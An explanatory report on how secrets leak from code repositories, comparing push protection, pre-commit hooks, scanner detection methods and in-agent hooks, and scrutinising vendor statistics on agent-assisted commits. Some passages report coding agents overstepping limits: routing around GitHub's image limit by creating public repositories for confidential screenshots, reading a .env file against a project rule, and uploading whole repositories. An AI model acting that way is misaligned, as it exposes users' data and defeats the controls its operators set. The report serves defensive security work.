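GitLab also publishes a list of what it doesn't scan, which includes binary files, files or changes larger than 1 MiB, and pushes that change more than 350,000 lines. These limits keep large pushes from timing out. GitLab also doesn't check files in the initial push that creates a repository. In the hotel example, if the developer had asked the agent to put the site on GitLab for the first time, the check would have missed even the payment key. This gap matters more than the size limits because new projects are the most likely to lack an ignore rule for .env.

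Until version 17.11, GitLab scanned the full contents of every file that a push modified, so it could block a push that only fixed a typo if the file already contained a secret. It now scans only the changed lines, which interrupts developers less but misses secrets in the unchanged lines.

A developer can skip the check for a push, and GitLab describes legitimate reasons to do so, such as pushing a dummy secret for testing. Skipping doesn't require a second person's approval, but GitLab logs the account, time, project and commits. If the project also uses GitLab's separate scan after each push, that scan will still examine the commits.

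GitLab can also reject files by name, without checking their contents, through a feature called a push rule, which is available on the two paid tiers. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends using one to block the local settings file where Claude Code saves approved commands.

Unlike a scanner, this kind of rule doesn't have to recognise a secret to block it, so it stops a database password as easily as a payment key. But it works only if secrets are in files that nobody needs to share. A team could ban .env this way, but not CLAUDE.md, which developers commit on purpose, or ordinary source code.

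Push rules also have two practical weaknesses. The rule checks only files that a push adds, so later changes to a settings file already in the project go through. And when an administrator sets a rule for a group, GitLab copies it only to projects created afterwards, so someone has to set it separately in existing ones.

### How many secrets the check stops

In October 2026, GitHub reported that push protection blocks about 30 percent of newly detected secrets before they enter a repository's history (Help Net Security, *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*, 2026). GitHub finds the other 70 percent after they have been exposed.

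The 30 percent is a share of only the secrets that GitHub detects, so push protection must stop a smaller share of all secrets. The figure also doesn't show why the other 70 percent got through. Some were of types that GitHub reports but doesn't block, some may have gone to private repositories without protection, and some will have been pushed by people who overrode the block. Better detection would help only with the first of these causes.

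GitHub expects the new password model to more than double the number of secrets that push protection can stop. If the total number of secrets stayed the same, the share it can stop would rise from 30 percent to over 60 percent. But this is an estimate of what the model could stop, and many of those secrets will be in repositories whose owners haven't paid for it or turned it on.

Since 2023, organisations have been able to see how many secrets push protection caught in their own repositories, how many it blocked, and how many were pushed anyway, along with the reasons people gave. But GitHub's October figures don't include a platform-wide total for overrides, so outsiders can't tell whether developers usually accept a block or override it. The figures also don't separate agents from people.

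GitHub reported that the number of public pushes it screened grew by a factor of 2.84 between the second quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while the number containing secrets grew by a factor of 2.59. It found no statistically detectable trend in the share of pushes with a secret. The count of pushes with secrets covers only those in providers' recognisable formats.

The share did not fall after two years of blocked pushes, which suggests that push protection catches mistakes rather than preventing them. Some developers may have learned to check their files, only to be replaced by newcomers who had not.

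Truffle Security's archive offers some indirect evidence on whether blocking works. Cybernews reports that push protection has nearly eliminated exposed prefixed tokens for services such as GitHub, AWS and Slack. The researchers found only 260 working GitHub tokens, against 51,067 working connection strings for the database MongoDB. Push protection probably explains part of the low GitHub number, but not all of it. The count includes only credentials that still work, and some providers automatically revoke tokens that GitHub reports to them, so it also misses tokens that leaked and were then revoked.

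The archive also contained 6,819 working AWS keys and 9,189 for the email service SendGrid, both types that push protection covers. Many could have been pushed before GitHub made blocking the default, since the median exposure was more than two years and the default changed 18 months before the archive's data collection ended in August 2025.

### Leaks that an organisation's rules never see

An organisation's push rules apply only to its own repositories, and an agent can easily publish something elsewhere, as Glow Labs' study of leaked screenshots shows. The researchers found the images in over 900 public repositories. In 93 percent of cases, employees had created the repositories under their own usernames, Help Net Security reports.

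The employer's repository-level protection wouldn't have run, because the employer didn't own the repository. User-level protection applies when an employee pushes to a personal repository, but it looks for credentials in recognisable formats, and a screenshot of a billing page contains none. A rule blocking certain file names would have applied only to the employer's projects.

The result would have been somewhat better if the agents had been publishing text with keys in it, because GitHub's default check on public pushes would have stopped a recognisable key, even in a personal repository that the employer didn't know existed. That coverage is the strongest argument for turning the check on by default. But the employer wouldn't have been alerted if the employee had overridden the block, and a database password would probably have gone through.

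The habit can also spread within a company. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a skill (a reusable set of instructions) and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week. Some showed features weeks or months from release. At a financial firm, the leaked images included a withdrawal screen for a named client.

A lab test by Glow Labs suggests why this happens. Claude Code treated GitHub's limit on attaching images as a technical problem to get around, and created a public repository for its screenshots. The test didn't involve a blocked secret, so it doesn't show that agents would respond to push protection in the same way, but it suggests that organisations should be careful about assuming an agent will stop when one method is blocked.

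Glow Labs recommends configuring agents so that they can't work unattended, and having the security team control that configuration rather than each developer. This moves the check from the code host to the developer's machine, where the agent decides what to publish and where to send it.

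## Scanning on the developer's machine, before the commit

A check on the developer's machine can stop a secret before git records it. There is then no history to rewrite, and no need to revoke the secret if it hasn't gone anywhere else. Truffle Security's *Pre-commit hooks*, a guide to running its TruffleHog scanner before each commit, says this kind of prevention is always the best approach. The check doesn't depend on where the code is pushed, so it also covers private repositories whose owners don't pay for push protection and hosts that offer no scanning.

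Coding agents have given advocates a second argument for scanning on the developer's machine, because a secret can now leave the machine without a commit. GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to find out why a deployment is failing. The agent reads the .env file, or the file that holds the developer's Amazon cloud keys, and the contents go to the company that runs the model. No repository check runs because nothing has reached a repository. Jha and colleagues also note that agents can leak secrets in temporary outputs, which aren't saved in a form that a repository scanner could search.

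Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, adds that these copies are hard to clean up. They can stay for months in the logs of the model provider, or of a gateway between the user and the provider, where the secret's owner can't search for them. Replacing the key makes the copies useless, but the owner first has to know that it leaked.

GitGuardian and Sonar both sell the checks they argue for. A key in a provider's logs is also much less exposed than a key in a public repository, where anyone can copy it.

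### How a pre-commit hook works

A git hook is a program that git runs at a fixed point in an operation. Every new repository comes with a folder of sample hooks, `.git/hooks`, but none of them runs by default. If a developer puts an executable file named `pre-commit` in that folder, git runs it on each `git commit`, before recording the commit. If the program reports a failure, git abandons the commit and leaves the files staged.

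The hook can be simple. Bazel, an open-source build tool, has one in its code that searches staged files, except deleted ones, for access tokens from GitHub and from Buildkite, a build service. One pattern matches a GitHub prefix such as "ghp_" followed by 36 letters, digits or underscores. The script would miss both secrets in the hotel example, because neither is a GitHub or Buildkite token.

Most developers who want a hook use a ready-made scanner instead. Popular ones include TruffleHog, ggshield (GitGuardian's command-line tool) and Gitleaks, which is free and open source. A developer can set up Gitleaks with pre-commit, a widely used git hook manager, by adding a short configuration file to the project and running an install command.

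If the hotel developer had done this, `git add .` would still have staged the .env file, but Gitleaks would have searched the staged changes. If it had recognised the payment key, `git commit` would have failed and `git push` would have had nothing new to send. Git runs the hook whether a person or an agent types the command, and the agent sees the failure message and can fix the problem.

Truffle Security advises developers to stage and commit in separate steps, instead of using `git commit -am`, so that TruffleHog scans every change they mean to commit.

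### How a scanner decides what is a secret

Scanners usually start with a pattern. In Betterleaks, a scanner that Gitleaks' original author released in 2026, the rule for one type of GitHub token matches "github_pat_" followed by exactly 82 letters, digits or underscores. Ordinary text almost never matches such a pattern. The rule also lists "github_pat_" as a keyword, so the scanner can search for that first and run the slower pattern match only on text that contains it.

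Generic secrets have no prefix, so scanners rely on nearby words. The sample rule in Gitleaks' documentation uses the keywords "auth", "password" and "token". After a keyword, Gitleaks' built-in rule for generic secrets accepts a run of 10 to 150 letters, digits or a few punctuation marks, so a password containing "@" or "!" doesn't fit. Allowing more punctuation would catch more passwords, but also more email and web addresses.

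The sample settings for Betterleaks discard any string that contains "EXAMPLE" or "CHANGEME", since such strings are usually placeholders. Users can also exempt whole files, such as lists of checksums.

These rules work better on source code than on the instruction files that agents read. Chen and colleagues point out that existing detectors look for secrets in quoted strings in a program, but an agent skill may contain a secret in a plain English sentence.

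#### Measuring randomness

After a generic pattern matches a string, many scanners check how random the string looks. They usually measure its entropy, which is higher when the next character is harder to guess. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string.

The password "mcjrx4" has six different characters, each one-sixth of the string, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits per character. Gitleaks requires 3.5 for generic secrets, so it would not flag this password.

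It would dismiss many better passwords too. A string's entropy can't exceed log₂ of the number of different characters in it, so a string needs at least 12 different characters to reach 3.5. No password of 11 characters or fewer can pass, however random.

Rules for specific secrets can use a lower entropy threshold. In a sample from its documentation, Gitleaks reports the string `cafebabe:deadbeef`, which has an entropy of only 2.61. The string is assigned to a variable specific to one product, which is much better evidence of a secret than randomness.

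Entropy also causes false alarms, because checksums and randomly generated identifiers score as high as real keys. In *Rare Not Random*, a post on the lookingatcomputer blog, Zach Rice, who wrote Gitleaks and now leads Betterleaks, proposes a measure based on how language models split text into chunks called tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while an unusual string breaks into many short ones. Rice divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and treats a score below 2.5 as a sign of a secret. The string "lookingatcomputer" has 17 characters and splits into three tokens, so it scores about 5.7. The password "mcjrx4" splits into four tokens and scores 1.5.

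In Rice's test, this measure caught many more real secrets than entropy did. But it does badly on weak passwords such as "password123", which look too much like ordinary language, and entropy fails on that example too.

The new measure is one reason for Betterleaks. Another, according to *Introducing Betterleaks, an open source secrets scanner by the author of Gitleaks*, is that Rice no longer has full control of the Gitleaks name and code. Existing Gitleaks commands and settings work in Betterleaks. Betterleaks also looks inside encoded text by default, even text encoded two or three times, while Gitleaks does so only if the user turns the feature on. According to LinuxLinks, a software directory, the Gitleaks project describes its scanner as feature complete and plans only security fixes.

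#### Testing whether a key works

The best evidence that a string is a secret is that it works. Betterleaks can test a GitHub token by using it to request the account's details from GitHub. If GitHub returns a username, the token is valid, and Betterleaks records the username and the token's permissions. If GitHub rejects the request, the token is invalid. The result isn't always this clear, and lookingatcomputer's *Express YourCELf* lists six possible results, including "revoked" and "unknown".

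A live test removes nearly all false alarms, because a checksum mistaken for a secret won't log in to anything. But the scanner has to know which service to try, and a database password alone doesn't show where the database is. The database may also accept connections only from inside a company's network.

It therefore matters whether the hook blocks untested secrets. Truffle Security's sample hook blocks a commit if TruffleHog finds a working key, or a possible key whose status it couldn't determine. Developers who get too many false alarms can limit the results to keys that passed the test, but a working password that TruffleHog can't test would then go through. GitGuardian's ggshield blocks every secret it detects except those that GitGuardian has tested and found to be inactive. This is the safer choice for the hotel's database password, if ggshield recognises it.

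Gitleaks scans text on the developer's machine, while ggshield sends it to GitGuardian's servers for scanning. A company that uses ggshield therefore has to trust one more outside party with its code.

### Checks that run inside the agent's session

Since 2025, GitHub and several security companies have added checks that run while an agent is working. Some run only if the agent calls them, while others run automatically, whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

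#### Checks that the agent has to call

GitHub previewed secret scanning through its MCP server in March 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The agent sends its code changes to GitHub's scanner and gets back the location and details of any secrets found. It does this only when the user or a standing instruction asks for a scan. In GitHub's example, the user asks the agent to scan the current changes and show which lines to fix before committing. GitHub says that since the full release in May, the scan has also followed any custom push protection settings the repository or organisation already has, so the scan and push protection should agree about what counts as a secret.

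A skill can make the agent more likely to scan. GitGuardian's *Open-source agent skills* (2026) introduced a package that gives Claude Code and Cursor instructions for using ggshield. According to a later GitGuardian post, the skill's instructions are to scan when the agent handles credentials, edits a .env file, or prepares a commit or push. The developer no longer has to remember to ask for a scan, but the agent still has to follow the instructions. Rice expects agents to use Betterleaks in much the same way, running it as they run other command-line tools.

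#### Checks that the program enforces

GitHub checks what agents send through its MCP server for secrets, whether or not the agent requests a check. This covers actions such as creating an issue, as well as AI-generated responses. The check is on by default, but users can override a block in some cases.

GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about whether the check covers private repositories. The page about the MCP server includes private repositories that have GitHub's paid security package, while *About push protection* limits the check to public ones.

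The check covers only GitHub's own MCP server. Cantina, another security company, notes in *How to catch secret leaks in AI coding workflows before commit* that agents also use cloud consoles, ticketing systems and other MCP servers, which GitHub doesn't monitor. An agent that runs ordinary git commands doesn't go through GitHub's MCP server, so only the usual push protection applies.

A third kind of check uses hooks in the coding tool. Like git, tools such as Claude Code and Cursor can run another program at fixed points. GitGuardian's *Secret scanning for AI coding tools* (2026) announced ggshield's version of this check in April. It scans the user's prompts before they go to the model, and file reads, commands and MCP calls before the agent carries them out. If the agent in the deployment example tried to read .env, ggshield would find the secrets and block the read. Blocking the read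 would also stop an agent from copying a key from .env into a test file.

A command's output is harder to check because the command has already run. In Codex and Mistral Vibe, ggshield can withhold any output that contains a secret, so the model never receives it. In Claude Code, it can withhold output from shell commands and file reads but not from MCP calls. In Cursor and VS Code, it can only notify the developer, who should then treat the secret as exposed and replace it.

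Sonar sells similar plugins for several agents. It argues that a fixed rule should decide whether to block a secret, rather than the model that is about to send it.

| Check | What it scans | What starts it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP secret scanning | Code changes | The agent, on request | Does nothing unless the agent calls it |
| GitGuardian's skill | Files, staged changes and commits | The agent, following the skill | The agent may not follow it |
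| GitHub's MCP blocking | Actions taken through GitHub's server | GitHub's server | Other tools, including ordinary git |
| ggshield's hooks | Prompts, file reads, commands, MCP calls and outputs | The coding tool | Actions go ahead by default if ggshield can't scan them |
| Sonar's plugins | Prompts, file reads or both | The coding tool | Coverage depends on the agent |

Even enforced checks can let actions through unscanned. If ggshield has lost its login or can't reach GitGuardian's servers, it shows a warning and lets the action go ahead by default. GitGuardian's manual, *Secret scanning for AI coding tools*, explains that this keeps the coding tool usable, and that users can choose to block unscanned actions instead. The manual also warns that one supported agent, Kiro's command-line tool, reads ggshield's hook settings only when started in a particular mode, and doesn't indicate when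 it has ignored them.

Hooks in a coding tool also don't replace the git hook. The command `git add .` doesn't contain a secret, so a scan of the command finds nothing, even if the command stages a file full of keys. The git hook finds the keys because it scans the staged files. GitGuardian's setup command installs both kinds of hook.

Neither kind would necessarily stop the coding tool itself from sending files elsewhere. Sonar describes a security researcher who planted a dummy API key and database password in a .env file, then found them in the traffic of xAI's Grok Build agent, which was uploading whole repositories to cloud storage. Sonar uses the case to argue for scanning prompts and file reads, but a hook that runs only when the agent reads a file probably wouldn't have caught the upload if the program was doing it in the background.

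### What agent makers tell their agents

Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the agent, once included a line telling it never to commit changes unless explicitly asked. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a blog post comparing two versions of the prompt, reports that the line disappeared from one block, probably because Anthropic had trained the behaviour into the model. The rule may still appear elsewhere in the prompt, but it only covers when to commit, so it doesn't help a developer who asks for a commit without noticing that a staged file contains a key.

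In its security documentation, Anthropic advises people working with untrusted content to review commands before approving them and to verify proposed changes to critical files. This works only if people check, and most of the 14 developers who used Gemini CLI in the observation study did not look for security problems beyond those the task pointed out.

Developers can add their own rules in the project's instruction file, but agents don't always follow them. *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files* describes a developer using Claude through Cursor who had told it in AGENTS.md not to read the .env file, but Claude read it anyway. This single case doesn't show how often agents break such rules. OWASP recommends listing .env and key files in the coding tool's own exclusion settings, such as Cursor's `.cursorignore`.

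A useful rule also tells the agent what to do instead of hardcoding a password, since the agent may still have a failing test to fix. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), a study of whether agents keep to their instructions, uses a rule file that bans passwords in source code and tells the agent to get them from a secrets manager or environment variables. The file also repeats examples of what not to do, one of which shows a username and password in full. A project that copied this format with a real password would leak it through the rule file.

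Agents sometimes warn the developer about a hardcoded secret, but the developer can ignore the warning. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Rice believes that developers who let AI write most of their code are increasingly ignoring these warnings. The summary gives no figures.

### Why local checks need a server check as well

The main objection to local hooks is that each developer has to install them. Git doesn't copy active hooks when someone clones a repository, so even if the project includes a Gitleaks configuration file, the developer has to run the install command in each new clone. Truffle Security notes that git has no built-in way to install the same hooks across all of an organisation's repositories. It has seen a few large companies with mature central tools manage this, but many others have tried and fallen short.

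Pre-commit scanning is likely to be missing in places that need it. Companies tend to look after their main repositories and neglect their many small internal tools, but a working key is just as dangerous in a forgotten side project. Beginners who publish their first project with an agent's help are also among the people least likely to have heard of a pre-commit hook.

Installing hooks for a whole machine helps. Git has a setting that makes every repository on a computer use the same hooks folder, and Truffle Security's guide shows how to run TruffleHog this way. GitGuardian advises companies to install ggshield centrally, through the software they use to manage employees' computers, because asking developers to opt in leaves gaps where protection matters most. Central installation doesn't cover personal computers that the company doesn't manage.

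A developer, or an agent with the developer's access, can also skip or turn off a local hook.

A hook also checks each commit only once, so when the scanner is updated with a rule for a new type of key, the hook won't recheck earlier commits. Truffle Security therefore recommends combining pre-commit hooks with a check on the server that receives the push, a scan when the project is built and tested, and regular scans of everything already stored. The company makes a scanner that can do all of this, so the advice suits its business, but each check does cover a gap left by the others.

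Truffle Security quotes an unnamed security leader at a publicly traded technology company as saying that running TruffleHog in its push process stopped a number of real secrets from entering the main repository over six months. Developers could override the check and have a person review the push afterwards, but none had done so. The company had to configure the check separately for each repository, so it used the check only on the main one and relied on other scans for the rest.

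## Do agent-assisted commits leak secrets more often?

Agent-assisted commits leaked secrets about twice as often in 2025, according to the largest measurement available. The same data show the gap closing by December, and much of it may come from the size of agents' commits and the kinds of projects people use agents for. No published figures compare agent and human commits of the same size by similar developers, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from agents' behavior and how much from developers' choices.

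### Repositories set up for Copilot

The first widely quoted figure appeared in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025), which covers 2024. GitGuardian sampled 19,151 public repositories that used GitHub Copilot and found at least one leaked secret in 6.4 percent of them, compared with 4.6 percent of all public repositories (about 69.6 million). The claim that AI assistants raise the leak rate by 40 percent comes from this comparison.

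With a sample this large, chance can't explain the difference, but the way GitGuardian chose the sample might. It selected repositories with a configuration file that sets up the project's development environment in the editor Visual Studio Code and lists the Copilot extension. The file shows that Copilot was available to people who opened the project that way, but not that Copilot wrote any of the code. People who write such files are also probably building working software that connects to databases and paid services, while many public repositories never need a secret.

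GitGuardian makes this point about another group in the same report. It found leaks in 132 of 2,584 repositories that used a secrets manager (5.1 percent), which is also above the average. It warns that these numbers "are not directly comparable", because such repositories are more likely to handle sensitive information, so the higher rate doesn't show that secrets managers cause leaks. GitGuardian didn't give the same warning about Copilot, and headed that part of the report "Copilot increases secrets incidence rate by 40%".

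The figure is also weak evidence about coding agents. GitHub didn't preview its Copilot coding agent until May 2025, so in 2024 the extension mainly suggested code to a developer, who then staged and committed it. Because the figure is measured per repository, a project with thousands of commits counts the same as one with three, although it has had many more chances to leak a secret.

### Commits co-authored by Claude Code

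For 2025, GitGuardian compared commits instead of repositories. It counted a commit as Claude Code's if the message had a "Co-Authored-By" line with Anthropic's email address. There were 22 such commits in January and 2.16 million in December. Their leak rate for the year was 3.2 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for all 1.94 billion public commits.

GitGuardian's totals suggest that these percentages are the number of secrets per hundred commits. GitGuardian describes them as the share of commits that contain a secret, and press coverage such as SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* repeats that description. But dividing the 28.65 million new secrets GitGuardian found in 2025 by 1.94 billion commits gives about 1.5 secrets per hundred commits. The share of commits with a secret could also be 1.5 percent only if nearly every leaking commit contained exactly one,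 and a committed .env file often contains several.

GitGuardian counts leaked secrets rather than the commits that leak them, which affects the comparison between agents and humans. If 10 of every 1,000 human commits leaked one secret each, and 10 of every 1,000 agent commits leaked a .env file with two secrets in it, the agents' rate would be twice as high by GitGuardian's count, although both groups leaked equally often.

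A second problem is that the reported average for the year is higher than the rate in any month, which is impossible. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits (3.1 percent), about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, level with human commits.

The mismatch is larger than it looks, because so many of the year's commits came in December. Claude Code's commits were 0.4 percent of the total, or about 7.8 million. If the 2.16 million commits in December leaked 13 secrets per 1,000, and every other commit that year leaked at the August peak, the yearly rate would be:

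(5.6 million × 31 + 2.16 million × 13) ÷ 7.76 million ≈ 26 per 1,000

That is the highest yearly rate consistent with the monthly figures, and it is well below 32. GitGuardian must have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently, perhaps in how it treated repeated secrets, but it doesn't explain how. The human rate was about 13 per 1,000 in both August and December. If it was similar in the other months, then by the monthly count Claude Code's rate for the year was at most twice the human rate, and probably less.

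The early months deserve little weight. With 22 commits in January, a single leaked secret would have produced a rate of 45 per 1,000.

### Why the gap closed

GitGuardian notes that the drop coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and suggests that the model, or the way people worked with it, had improved. This is plausible, but the rate peaked in August, so it had probably started to fall before the release.

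Claude Code's users also changed as it grew from a few thousand commits a month to two million. The newcomers may have been working on different projects, under stricter company rules, or with more scanning.

GitHub may also have been blocking more secrets before they became public. GitGuardian says keys from new AI companies are more likely to get past GitHub's push protection, which takes time to cover new providers. It found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in 2025. Public counts include only secrets that got past push protection, so Claude Code's measured leak rate would fall as GitHub added detection for the keys Claude Code users tend to have, even if the agent kept making the same mistakes.

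Leaks from MCP configuration files also peaked in August, but they can't explain much of the gap. Their total for the year was less than a tenth of the number of secrets GitGuardian attributed to Claude Code's commits.

### What Claude Code added to the total

GitGuardian reports Claude Code's shares of commits and leaks, which are enough to estimate how many extra secrets leaked because of its higher rate.

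| 2025 | Claude Code co-authored commits | All public commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 7.8 million (0.4%) | 1.94 billion |
| Secrets | 258,000 (0.9%) | 28.65 million |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 33 | 15 |

Claude Code's 7.8 million commits leaked about 143,000 more secrets than the roughly 115,000 expected at the average rate. The total number of leaked secrets grew by about 7.3 million in 2025, so these extra leaks made up roughly 2 percent of the growth. If unlabelled agents had also made four times as many commits as Claude Code, at the same leak rate, the combined share would have been only about 10 percent.

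Most of the growth in leaked secrets in 2025 came from people publishing more code. Secrets grew by 34 percent and commits by 43 percent, so the number of secrets per 1,000 commits fell from about 15.7 to 14.8. The number of active developers grew by 33 percent, so secrets per developer hardly changed. Over the longer period since 2021, which GitGuardian emphasises, leaks grew faster than the number of developers (152 percent against 98 percent).

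A longer series from Truffle Security's archive of public code points the same way. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives the number of credentials that still worked in July 2026 per million files, grouped by the year the files were last changed. The rate rose from 3.72 for 2014 to 11.09 for 2023, then to 11.62 for the first seven months of 2025. More than 90 percent of the rise had happened by 2023, before Claude Code existed.

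Owners have had more time to revoke older keys, so the early figures are probably too low and the real rise before 2023 smaller than it looks. The archive also ends on 7 August 2025, before most of that year's agent-assisted commits.

Agents' share of commits has grown since then. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), a blog post about 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages, reports that the share of commits with a declared AI contribution rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. If agents made 5 percent of all public commits and leaked at 2.2 times the human rate, GitGuardian's yearly figure for 2025, they would account for about 10 percent of all leaked secrets and raise the total by about 6 percent. If they leaked at the December rate, they would leak no more than the same number of human commits. Their effect on the total therefore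 depends on which of GitGuardian's two figures better describes agents now.

### Larger commits, newer projects and newer developers

At the August peak, Claude Code's commits contained 2.4 times as many secrets per commit as others. Its commits were also about twice as long, so they contained only about 1.2 times as many secrets per line. If the chance of a leak grows in proportion to the amount of code, commit length explains most of the gap.

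The chance of leaking a secret may not grow in proportion to the size of the commit. A developer who commits a .env file by accident leaks the same few lines whether the rest of the commit has 30 lines or 600. Larger commits can contain more hardcoded keys, though, because more code that calls outside services means more places to put one. GitGuardian has the data to publish leak rates by commit size, which would show how the two are related.

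*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that Claude Code's commits were still larger than people's at the end of 2025. In its sample of 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories, the median Claude Code commit between June 2025 and August 2026 changed 60 lines, and the median human commit changed 21. If Claude Code's commits were also still larger across GitHub in December 2025, when the two leak rates were equal, then Claude Code was leaking fewer secrets per line than people were.

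A project's age also affects the risk of a leak, because first commits add everything at once, often before anyone has written an ignore rule. GitGuardian's report on 2024 describes a developer who ran `git add .` for a first commit and published 21,986 files, including a command history that contained several GitHub access tokens. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the very start or after years of development. If agent-assisted commits include an unusually large share of first commits, they will leak more even if agents stage files as carefully as people do.

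Beginners could have a similar effect. GitGuardian reports that 54 percent of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. It doesn't give leak rates by experience for agent users or for other developers, so it's unclear how much of the gap beginners explain.

Finally, the scanner may be better at finding the kinds of secrets that agent users have. Many of the detectors GitGuardian added in 2025 recognise keys for AI services, and people who code with Claude are probably more likely than others to build software that uses those services. But AI service keys made up only 4.5 percent of all the secrets GitGuardian found, so this could explain a doubling only if those keys were far more common in Claude Code's commits.

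### Agent work without a label

All of these comparisons depend on labels that developers can remove and that some tools never add. Khosravani and Mockus searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents, using bot accounts, commit messages, author names and configuration files. In an October 2025 snapshot, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching by bot account alone would have found 3.3 percent of them.

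GitGuardian's method, which looks for the co-author line, works much better for Claude Code than for other tools. In a snapshot from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for the AI code editor Cursor in 28,909 projects, but no commits marked as Cursor's. They found Copilot configuration files in 92,276 projects, but Copilot marks in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits. GitGuardian would have counted nearly all of that work as human.

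If agents leak secrets more often than people do, counting unlabelled agent commits as human makes the gap look smaller. Suppose people leak 10 secrets per 1,000 commits and agents leak 30. If a fifth of the commits counted as human were made by agents, the human rate would appear to be 14 per 1,000, and agents would appear to leak about twice as often as people instead of three times.

The labelled commits may also be unrepresentative of agents' work. Developers who have never opened Claude Code's settings keep the co-author line. If they also tend not to set up a .gitignore, the labelled commits will leak more than agent commits in general. But some developers may keep the line because their project has strict rules about disclosing AI use, and those projects may be strict about secrets as well.

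Researchers can't reliably recover the missing labels from the code. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from their commits and trained programs to tell agent commits from human ones. The best program was good at ranking commits by how likely they were to be an agent's. But agents had made only about 6 percent of the commits, and two out of three commits it flagged were labelled human. The program relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change, not on the code itself.

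Even people who look closely at a code change can disagree about whether AI wrote it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a proposed change to an open-source media player that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no agent label, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

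### Developers at large companies

Comparing developers instead of commits avoids some of these problems. Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that developers who used AI assistants exposed two types of credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud nearly twice as often as those who didn't. The exposures were in private repositories, which GitGuardian's public counts don't cover.

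Apiiro also found that the developers who used AI made three to four times as many commits. Apiiro doesn't state whether "nearly twice as often" is a rate per developer or per commit, but the wording suggests per developer. If so, the developers who used AI leaked a half to two-thirds as many of these credentials per commit as their colleagues. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI-assisted commit is more likely to contain a secret. An employer might still care more about the rate per developer, since twice as many exposed keys from the same staff means twice as many to replace.

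The study's design is also unclear because accounts of it differ. Apiiro describes several thousand developers at Fortune 50 companies (the 50 largest in the US by revenue) who used various assistants. SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes a single Fortune 20 company, with more than 7,000 developers, 62,000 repositories and one assistant, GitHub Copilot.

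SiliconANGLE reports that developers who didn't use Copilot were more likely to expose generic API tokens, a finding that Apiiro's own post leaves out. So each group did worse on a different kind of secret, and neither article gives a total. Teams that chose Copilot, a Microsoft product, may have used Azure more and so had more Azure keys to leak.

Apiiro's best-known number, a tenfold rise in security findings, covers every kind of flaw, mainly problems with open-source dependencies and insecure coding. The rise is in new findings per month between December 2024 and June 2025, when AI assistants were probably writing more of the code each month.

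### Pull requests written by agents

Academic researchers have mostly studied pull requests, because several cloud agents open them under their own accounts. For *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) selected 675 pull requests that dealt with security from 33,596 by agents in popular repositories. They ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known kinds of flaws, on the project before and after each change to count only the flaws that the agent had introduced.

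Semgrep reported 853 new flaws in 104 of the 675 pull requests. Of these flaws, 48 (about 6 percent) were hardcoded credentials. At most 48 pull requests (7 percent) therefore had one, and probably fewer did, since the flaws were concentrated in a small number of pull requests, including one with 109.

This rate is much higher than GitGuardian's 33 secrets per 1,000 commits, but the two aren't comparable. A pull request can contain many commits, changes about security are more likely than others to touch logins and passwords, and Semgrep can flag a made-up password in a test. Rabbi and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on pull requests by people, so their study can't show whether agents do worse.

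Pull requests also come from a different mix of agents than commits do. Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenAI's Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent but hardly appeared in commit records, while Claude Code was prominent in commits and almost absent from pull requests. A count based on pull requests missed 79 percent of the projects where they found Claude Code commits. Rabbi and colleagues' results therefore can't confirm or refute GitGuardian's, which are about Claude Code.

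Figures for 2026 have a similar limitation. Cybernews reports Apiiro's count of secrets in the settings files where Claude Code saves approved commands. Only Claude Code creates these files, so there is no human rate to compare the count with.

### Relying on a seller's numbers

GitGuardian and Apiiro, which made the two comparisons with a human group, both sell protection against leaks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), an academic analysis of how agents handle credentials, separates vendors' measurements from peer-reviewed research and says vendor literature often mixes the two. It concludes from GitGuardian's count for 2024 only that developers who build agents work in an environment where many credentials are already exposed.

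GitGuardian's commercial interest shows most clearly in what it chose to emphasise. In the executive summary of its report on 2025, it says in the present tense that developers who rely on Claude Code leak secrets at twice the baseline rate. It doesn't mention until page 15 that the rates had become equal by December. Still, GitGuardian published the December figure, the monthly series and enough totals for outsiders to check the arithmetic, which is much more than Apiiro published.

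GitGuardian's choices about what to count can also matter more than the difference it measured. It first reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024. A year later, after improving its filter for false alarms and rescanning the old commits, it lowered that total to about 21 million. Rescanning was right, because otherwise the growth in 2025 would have appeared to be only 21 percent. But the new filter removed about 2.4 million secrets, roughly 17 times the number of extra leaks from Claude Code's commits.

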